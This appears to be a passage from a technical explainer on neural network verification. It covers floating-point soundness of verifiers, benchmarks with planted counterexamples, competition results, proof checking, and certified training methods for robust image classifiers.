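That interval is wide only because the example uses enormous numbers. Single-precision numbers just below 1 are about 0.00000006 apart, so if a running total stays between −1 and 1, a thousand additions move each end of its interval outwards by less than 0.00006. In double precision, the limit is about 10^−13.

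DeepZ applies outward rounding to zonotopes. Singh and colleagues store each coefficient as a small interval, round its ends outwards and add further error terms because the order of floating-point additions affects the result. DeepZ was still as precise as Fast-Lin, which does not allow for rounding, and up to 2.5 times as fast. Because the two programs differ in other ways, the comparison does not isolate how much outward rounding slows the analysis or loosens the bounds, but the effect was evidently tolerable.

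However, outward rounding does not cover every order of addition. A verifier that computes (2^53 − 2^53) + 1 never needs to round, so it returns the interval [1, 1]. This is correct for real numbers but excludes the 0 that a machine would compute if it added the 1 before subtracting 2^53.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if it bounds the output that exact arithmetic would give. They call it practically sound if it bounds every output that the deployed network can produce, with whatever precision and order of operations the deployment uses.

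Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic with outward rounding is theoretically sound for sums. It is also practically sound if the deployed network always adds in one known order and the verifier uses the same order and precision. If the deployed network can add in any order, an interval computed in one order misses a possible output for some sums. DeepPoly and CROWN reduce to interval arithmetic on sums of constants, so they have the same limitation. DeepZ's extra error terms widen the interval, but Szász and colleagues prove that it can still miss an output. DeepZ's claim to floating-point soundness therefore holds for the exact output, but not for the output of every machine that might run the network.

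No simple rule gives the worst order. Adding the terms from largest to smallest does not always give the lowest result, nor does adding them in order of absolute value. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard.

A verifier does not need the worst order, though, only a bound that covers it. Under the usual rounding to the nearest number, each double-precision addition changes its result by at most one part in 2^53. In a sum of n numbers, each number passes through at most n − 1 additions. In any order, the computed sum therefore differs from the true one by at most about

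(n − 1) × 2^−53 × (|x1| + … + |xn|).

For the three-term sum, the error bound is 4, which gives the interval [−3, 5]. This interval contains both computed results but is wider than the interval [0, 2] from outward rounding, so covering every order of summation is another over-approximation. In single precision the factor is 2^−24, so a neuron with 1,000 terms whose absolute values add up to 10 has an error bound of about 0.0006. Later layers can amplify that error.

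*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) used floating-point error to show that two verifiers were unsound, and said the field had paid too little attention to the problem. Researchers have also deliberately built networks for which verifiers accept properties that the running network violates because of numerical error. Szász and colleagues used such networks to test eight verifiers in ten configurations, including DeepZ, DeepPoly and β-CROWN, on the first 100 MNIST test images. Each configuration failed at least two of the four new tests, so none is practically sound. The tests do not measure how often a proof about an ordinary network is false.

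Szász and colleagues do not offer a practically sound verifier, and expect that one would need strong assumptions about the deployment. The simplest approach is to fix the hardware, the precision and the order of operations, and have the verifier follow them exactly. This limits the proof to one setup and may rule out faster parallel arithmetic. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, where quantisation has a bounded rounding error and practically sound verification is possible.

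Verifying large networks quickly can conflict with floating-point soundness. Ladner and colleagues report that PyRAT's developers claim this soundness for its calculations on an ordinary processor, but PyRAT can use a graphics processor to handle large networks.

### Planted counterexamples

Testing a verifier for false proofs is hard because nobody knows the right answer to most difficult problems. In the 2023 competition, Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, reported proofs for every property in a group of vision transformers, and no other tool could find a counterexample. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem in how Marabou used an external solver.

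Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench* to test verifiers on networks with known faults. They trained 26 small networks, with 10 to 75 inputs, to misclassify ten chosen points each. They also trained the networks to resist attacks everywhere else, so that a verifier's usual search for counterexamples would fail and it would go on to attempt a proof. They then kept only the 206 faults that strong attacks could not find. The benchmark also has 260 problems without planted faults, so that developers cannot assume every property is false.

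Zhou and colleagues gave each verifier 100 seconds per problem. Any proof of a property with a planted counterexample is false.

| Verifier | False proofs | Networks affected |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | 10 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 7 | 2 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | 10 | 2 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 4 | 2 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | 3 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | 0 |
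| PyRAT | 0 | 0 |

Nineteen of the older Marabou's 29 false proofs were on the two vision transformers, which PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou could not run.

The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from a library that both use to compute bounds. Its code for average pooling, a layer that replaces each small window of an image with its mean, was correct only when the step between windows equaled the window size. Otherwise it gave false bounds without warning, so the two verifiers could give the same wrong answer. The developers have since fixed the bug. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown, although its developers suspect the interaction with a commercial solver. Rounding is not known to have caused any of these failures.

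The benchmark mainly catches large errors. To measure its sensitivity, Zhou and colleagues added faults to α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, then tested them on four of the networks. When they shrank the input region and the bounds on hidden neurons, the first false proof appeared only at a reduction of 26 to 50 per cent, depending on the network and the verifier. When they made the verifiers skip some of the cases created by splitting, they had to drop at least 38 per cent to get a false proof. A rounding error of one part in a million would almost certainly go unnoticed. A verifier that never proves anything would also pass, so a clean result means little unless we also know how many true properties the verifier can prove.

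### Conflicting answers in competitions

When two tools disagree in the verification competition, the one that reports a violation must supply a counterexample, which the organisers can check by running the network once. If the counterexample is valid, every tool that claimed a proof receives the 150-point penalty.

Rounding makes even this check difficult. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that fell outside the stated limits by no more than a small tolerance. Suppose the property is that the example network's output y never exceeds 2, and the tolerance is 0.0001. The input x1 = 1.00005, x2 = 0 gives y = 2.0001, so it would count as a counterexample even though it lies outside the input region. A proof that y never exceeds 2 within the region would still be correct, so one tool could earn points for the proof and another for the counterexample.

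Since 2026 the input has had to lie exactly within the region. The organisers run the network in one fixed software environment and check the output. If the output violates the property only when they allow a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still earns its points, but the result does not count against tools that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this run also rounds, so some borderline cases could come out differently in another environment.

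In the main track in 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong result.

| Tool | Correct results | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| Agate | 254 | 955 |

The count includes missing and invalid counterexamples, so not all of these are false proofs. Agate's developer blames its poor score partly on a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. SobolBox searches for the extreme outputs and reports a proof if the ones it finds are acceptable. Its developer describes these results as unsound because they rest on an under-approximation.

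The count also misses any false proof for which no tool found a counterexample. Two groups of problems in the competition help catch such proofs. The networks that encode 3-SAT formulas have known answers, with 50 true properties and 50 false ones. The second group comes from SoundnessBench. Kaulen and colleagues reported that every SoundnessBench problem used in 2025 had a counterexample, so any claimed proof pointed to a bug.

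### Proving the rules and checking the proofs

A bound can be false because the mathematical rule behind it is wrong, even if the program implements the rule correctly. Researchers usually prove such rules by hand. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) presents ProveSound, a program that can prove them automatically. The user writes the rule in a language called ConstraintFlow, in which DeepPoly takes 20 lines. ProveSound then uses an SMT solver to search for values that satisfy the rule's assumptions but violate its conclusion.

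Take the upper line for an unstable ReLU neuron. The assumption is that l ≤ z ≤ u with l < 0 < u, and the conclusion is

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

If z is negative, the left side is 0 and the right side is at least 0. If z is not negative, the inequality simplifies to z ≤ u, which is true by assumption. The solver therefore finds no counterexample. If someone had mistakenly written the line as uz/(u − l), the solver could return l = −1, u = 1 and z = 1, where the ReLU gives 1 but the line gives 1/2.

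Covering every possible network is harder, because DeepPoly's bounds can refer to neurons in any earlier layer. ProveSound uses a "symbolic DNN", a small network with unknown values that represents every part of a real network to which the rule could apply. Singh, Sarita and colleagues report that this lets them verify rules for networks with any number of layers, each with millions of parameters.

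ProveSound checks the rule separately from the software that implements it. It could catch a wrong formula for a pooling layer, but not necessarily a program that applies the right formula to the wrong kind of layer. The DeepPoly specification uses real numbers, so a proof of the rule also does not cover rounding in the verifier or in the deployed network.

Another remedy is for the verifier to produce a certificate, a record of its proof that a separate, simpler program can check. For the claim that the example network's output stays below 2.5, the certificate could list the three cases from the branch-and-bound proof and the inequalities that bound each one.

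| Case | Inequalities to add | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron inactive | y ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1, x1/2 ≤ 1/2, −x2/2 ≤ 1/2 | y ≤ 2 |
| Both active | y = 2·x1, 2·x1 ≤ 2 | y ≤ 2 |
| First active, second inactive | y = x1 + x2, x1 ≤ 1, x2 ≤ 1 | y ≤ 2 |

The checker confirms that the cases cover every input, that each inequality is valid and that the sums are right. It can use exact fractions, so rounding during the search can't make the final proof false. The search can use any heuristic or solver, since the checker rejects a faulty result.

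The main drawback of certificates is their size, because each case needs its own entry. Reluplex used 1.5 million case splits on one ACAS Xu property, so a certificate for that result would have needed more than a million entries. Zhou and colleagues also note that existing proof-producing verifiers work with only one base verifier, so they can't check the answers of most others. Ladner and colleagues describe certificates for every claimed proof as a longer-term goal for the competition. Even then, a certificate about the real-valued network would not guarantee that the bound holds for the deployed one.

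### Whether tighter methods are more exposed

A loose bound gives some protection against small errors. If a method proves y ≤ 2.4 when the true maximum is 2, an error of 0.1 in the calculation does not make the conclusion false. An exact method can prove properties that are only just true, such as y < 2.0000001, and then even a tiny error can make the conclusion false.

Some of the test results fit this argument. The verifiers in SoundnessBench tolerated large artificial errors before giving a false proof, probably in part because their bounds were loose. In one test, Szász and colleagues found that the four configurations based on DeepZ or DeepPoly gave the right answer and the other six did not. They suggest that wider intervals may have covered the bad output by luck. In a test designed to expose errors in optimisation solvers, DeepPoly was correct but RefinePoly, which uses a mixed-integer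 solver to tighten DeepPoly's bounds, was not. RefinePoly's error may come from the solver rather than from the tighter bounds.

The competition results show no clear link between tightness and wrong results. α,β-CROWN, which solved the most problems, had only one wrong result, while SuperSimple, which never splits cases, had 14. The pooling bug was in the quick-bound code that loose and tight methods share. Careful programming and testing may therefore matter more than tightness.

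SoundnessBench and the tests by Szász and colleagues both use networks built to expose errors, so neither can show whether computed bounds hold for ordinary networks as they run. A better test would record the margin by which each proof succeeds and compare it with a worst-case bound on rounding error. If most margins were far larger than that bound, rounding could invalidate only a few proofs, which could then be rechecked with a slower method.

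## Whether to train networks that are easy to bound

Certified training, unlike the verifiers described so far, changes the network itself so that a quick bound is tight on it. Using a quick bound, Salman and colleagues proved far more images robust on a network trained to suit that bound than on one trained against attacks. Researchers disagree about whether to train networks this way because those trained to suit a bound usually classify ordinary images less accurately.

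### Training on the worst case

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, usually the cross-entropy. For an input x with correct class c, this is

log(1 + sum of exp(f_j(x) − f_c(x)) over the wrong classes j).

Robust training would ideally minimise the largest loss anywhere in the input region, but finding that maximum is as hard as exact verification. Adversarial training uses the loss at an input found by an attack, which may be lower than the true maximum. Interval training, the method of Gowal and colleagues, computes the loss from interval upper bounds on the differences f_j − f_c, so the result is never lower than the true maximum.

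Suppose there are two classes and the wrong class trails by 2 on the original image, so the ordinary loss is 0.13. An attack narrows the gap to 1, which raises the loss to 0.31. Under the interval bound, the wrong class could lead by 1, which would give a loss of 1.31. The true worst-case loss lies between 0.31 and 1.31, and interval training reduces the upper bound.

Training can tighten the bounds by making neurons stable. If a neuron's input ranges over [l, u], its output interval has width u − l when the neuron is always active, u when it is unstable and 0 when it is always inactive. Training can remove a neuron's contribution to the looseness by lowering its constant until it is inactive throughout the region around an image. Smaller weights also help because they narrow the input interval, which makes it less likely to contain zero. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On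 the Paradox of Certified Training*, observed neurons becoming stable as they trained with a close relative of interval bounds. But a neuron that is always inactive in that region contributes nothing to the classification of the image, and small weights limit how sharply the network can distinguish images.

Training also changes the signs of the weights. In a two-layer linear network, interval bounds are exact on every box only if all paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign. The example network fails this test even without its ReLUs, because x2 reaches y with weight 1 through one neuron and −1 through the other. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* shows that when a network with d inputs, d outputs and no zero weights meets this condition, only 2d − 1 of the d² signs in its overall matrix can be chosen freely, or 19 of 100 for d = 10. The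 paper also finds that interval training makes interval bounds nearly exact for ReLU networks, and attributes their loss of accuracy to this restriction.

An untrained network has very wide intervals, so training on the full region from the start is unstable. Gowal and colleagues widened the region over hundreds of epochs (passes through the training data) while shifting emphasis from the ordinary loss to the worst-case loss. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* shortened this schedule with a different weight initialisation and an added penalty.

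The schedule can also adapt to the network's progress. *BernBRS* (2026), which trains networks built from Bernstein polynomials instead of ReLUs, starts at a tenth of the target radius. After each epoch, it measures certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and a verifier proves robust. It then multiplies the radius by 1.25 if certified accuracy is at least 80 per cent and by 0.8 otherwise. If certified accuracy reaches 80 per cent in every epoch, the radius reaches its target after 11 epochs.

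### Why looser bounds can train better networks

Jovanović and colleagues found that tighter bounds gave worse training, even though they come closer to the true worst case. They trained the same networks with each of five relaxations and certified each network with the relaxation used to train it. The tightness score in the table summarises how much each relaxation could prove about one ordinarily trained MNIST network over a range of region sizes. A higher score means a tighter relaxation.

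| Relaxation used in training | Tightness score | Certified, MNIST, ε = 0.3 | Certified, CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ or Fast-Lin | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN or DeepPoly | 3.36 | 70.2% | out of memory |

hBox tracks linear dependence between neurons but replaces each unstable neuron with a plain interval. CROWN-IBP (R) uses intervals for the hidden neurons and CROWN for the output.

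The hBox result is especially puzzling because hBox can certify every image that intervals can certify on the same network. If training always found the best weights, hBox would score at least as high as intervals, so its lower score must come from training failing to find them.

Jovanović and colleagues propose two causes. One is discontinuity, where a tiny change in a weight makes the bound jump. Their example has an input x in [−1, 1], an adjustable constant w and the output

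ReLU(x + w) + 1.

For w between −1 and 1, the true minimum is 1, and the interval bound is exact. CROWN also gives 1 when w is at most 0, because it uses a lower line with slope 0. Just above 0, it switches to a line with slope 1 and its bound becomes w, which is only 0.1 at w = 0.1. Training follows the gradient of the bound, so it increases w to raise the bound gradually, although lowering w to 0 would immediately raise the bound to 1.

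The other cause is sensitivity, meaning how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. If the first layer's weights move along a straight line, the interval bound is piecewise linear. DeepZ and CROWN divide by u − l at every unstable neuron, so their bounds are ratios of polynomials. With two ReLU layers and 100 neurons per layer, those polynomials can reach degree 60,000. Such a function can have many local optima where training gets stuck.

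Jovanović and colleagues also tested discontinuity more directly and found that frequent jumps in the bounds can ruin training even when the bounds are tighter. They deliberately widened the intervals before every ReLU. Widening each end by a fixed 1.5 gave a network with a certified accuracy of 77.3 per cent on MNIST. Widening the ends by varying amounts of up to 1.5 gave tighter bounds but introduced jumps. With few jumps, certified accuracy rose to 79.6 per cent. With the most frequent jumps, it fell to 11.3 per cent, about what a network would get by always answering with the same digit.

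The two causes don't explain the whole ranking. CROWN-IBP (R) is both discontinuous and highly sensitive, but it did better than DeepZ, which is continuous. It also beat intervals on one network for classifying clothing images, by 41.1 to 40.4 per cent. Jovanović and colleagues modified the tighter relaxations to remove the unfavourable properties, but the changes often made another property worse, and none of the modified versions outperformed intervals. Changing the relaxation during training can work better, and the hybrid method CROWN-IBP, which moves from CROWN-based bounds to intervals, often beats interval training.

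### What networks with tight bounds can compute

*Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2019) shows that requiring tight interval bounds does not, in general, rule out a good classifier. For any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region, and any error δ > 0, there is a finite ReLU network whose interval bounds on every box in the region are within δ of the true minimum and maximum of f on that box.

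The proof cuts the range of f into thin slices and builds a small network for each slice, which outputs 0 where f is well below the slice and 1 where f is well above it. The full network adds these outputs and multiplies the sum by the slice thickness. On a given box, the interval bounds on these outputs are exactly 1 for slices well below the minimum of f, exactly 0 for slices well above the maximum, and [0, 1] for slices well between the two. Only the few slices near the minimum or maximum can add error, so thinner slices give tighter bounds but need a larger network. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) extends this kind of result to networks that round their calculations.

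There are also impossibility results. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) implies that no finite ReLU network can compute |x| exactly and also have exact interval bounds on every box. The obvious network is

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),

for which intervals give [0, 2] when x is in [−1, 1]. Adding a layer that computes 1 − ReLU(1 − y) leaves the output unchanged for these inputs and tightens the interval to [0, 1], which is exact. But on the smaller box [−1/2, 1/2], the new network still gives [0, 1], while the true range is [0, 1/2]. The same limit applies to the example network, which computes |x2| when x1 = 0.

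Tighter relaxations remove this limit only for functions of one input. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) asked which piecewise linear functions can be expressed by a finite ReLU network that a given relaxation bounds exactly on every box.

| Relaxation | Functions of one input that allow exact bounds |
|---|---|
| Intervals | all monotone functions, but not all convex ones |
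| DeepPoly with a fixed lower slope, or the triangle | all monotone and all convex functions |
| Joint relaxation of a whole layer | all piecewise linear functions |

With two inputs, even the triangle relaxation fails on

max(x1, x2) = x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2).

For inputs in [0, 1], it allows (x1 + x2 + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5, although the true maximum is 1. Baader and colleagues prove that every other finite ReLU network for this function has the same problem on at least one box. This is surprising because the function never decreases as an input grows, so evaluating it at two corners gives its exact range.

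These theorems do not contradict each other. The approximation theorem allows an error δ, and the network can grow as δ shrinks, whereas the impossibility results require one finite network with no error. Verification rarely needs exact bounds. If the correct class leads by at least 0.5 throughout a region, a bound accurate to within 0.1 is enough to prove robustness.

The impossibility results alone therefore cannot explain why certified training reduces accuracy. But the approximation theorem does not show that the network it guarantees has a practical size or that training can find it. Baader and colleagues suggest that tighter relaxations give exact bounds for more networks, so training with them could produce better networks if the optimisation problems were solved.

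### Combining bounds with attacks

Later methods rely less heavily on interval bounds. SABR applies them to a small box around an adversarial example instead of the whole region. TAPS uses intervals for the first part of the network and an attack for the rest. MTL-IBP mixes the two losses as

α × interval loss + (1 − α) × attack loss.

In the two-class example, α = 0.1 gives a loss of 0.41, which may be below the true worst-case loss. A low training loss therefore does not prove that the worst-case loss is low. The final guarantee is still sound, because a separate verifier checks the trained network with branch and bound.

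Two methods from 2026 train a "student" network to imitate a "teacher", a network trained against attacks, while keeping the student's interval bounds narrow. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) introduces CC-Dist, which trains the student to match the teacher's values just before the last layer. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduces AD-CERT, which trains the student so that its class probabilities on attacked images match the teacher's on the original images.

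The weight on the interval loss controls the trade-off. When Melis and colleagues reduced this weight on TinyImageNet, accuracy rose on both unaltered and attacked images. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then fell sharply once the weight became too small.

### The cost on CIFAR-10

The table gives results on CIFAR-10 when each colour value may change by up to 2/255. Accuracy under attack is measured with AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks. The true share of robust images lies between the values in the last two columns.

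| Network | Unaltered images | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval training | 67.49% | – | 55.99% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | – | 64.41% |
| CC-Dist | 81.59% | 70.62% | 64.43% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| Teacher for CC-Dist | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| Teacher for AD-CERT | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |

The certified figures for the teachers come from small samples because these networks are slow to verify. De Palma used the first 500 test images, while Melis and colleagues tried only ten and proved none within 1,000 seconds each. The standard-width network in the competition report by Ladner and colleagues had slightly higher accuracy than both students on unaltered images, and slightly higher certified accuracy.

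AD-CERT's student is 9.46 percentage points less accurate than its teacher on unaltered images and 4.02 points less accurate under attack. The student's true robust accuracy is between 65.08 and 68.39 per cent. The teacher's could be anywhere from near zero to 72.41 per cent, so the teacher may be more robust. The main benefit of certified training here is that it makes robustness provable, though it may also make the network slightly less robust.

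Training networks to be easy to bound lowers their accuracy more when the regions are larger. At a radius of 8/255, AD-CERT's student has 53.69 per cent accuracy on unaltered images, almost 20 points below its teacher, and 35.84 per cent certified accuracy. Plain interval training reaches 35.28 per cent certified accuracy, so newer methods have barely improved it. SortNet, whose architecture limits its Lipschitz constant to 1, reaches 40.39 per cent, and De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at this radius.

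Some of the apparent progress at small radii also comes from tuning. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned four methods with the same budget. At 2/255, CROWN-IBP gained nearly 6 points of accuracy on unaltered images over the best published results. At 8/255, all four methods performed similarly, and plain interval training was among the best when accuracy on unaltered images mattered most. Earlier comparisons therefore understated how well the older methods work.

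Published results may also be too high, because researchers often tune their settings on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on a separate part of the training data instead, the trade-offs were worse for every method. *BernBRS* uses test images even during training, because its rule for widening the region depends on certified accuracy on the first 2,000 test images.

### When retraining is an option

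The best argument for certified training is that even current verifiers can prove almost nothing about the teachers, although attacks fail on more than 70 per cent of the images at 2/255. Certified training also makes it practical to limit verification time. For MTL-IBP's networks at this radius, Kaulen and colleagues cut the limit per image from 1,000 to 100 seconds, which reduced the total from 1,311 to 208 hours without changing which settings gave the best trade-offs. They recommend that researchers aim for networks that are quick to verify instead of using ever longer time limits to prove robustness on a few more images.

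The approach suits developers who control the training and know in advance which input changes matter. The results above cover independent changes to each colour value, and Kaulen and colleagues caution that their findings may not carry over to other kinds of change. Accuracy is also much lower on harder datasets. On a version of ImageNet reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, CC-Dist classified 28.62 per cent of unaltered images correctly, and its certified accuracy was 14.12 per cent even though changes were limited to 1/255.

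More training data can help, but with diminishing returns. According to *Lipschitz Thinking*, one study of networks with built-in Lipschitz bounds found that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5 per cent to certified accuracy, so a second gain of the same size would need four times the original data.

Certified training cannot verify an existing network, because retraining produces a different function and a proof about the new network does not apply to the old one. The existing network could serve as a teacher, but its student would still be a new network with different errors. De Palma also found that teachers without adversarial training gave worse results, so an ordinary network already in use would be a poor teacher.
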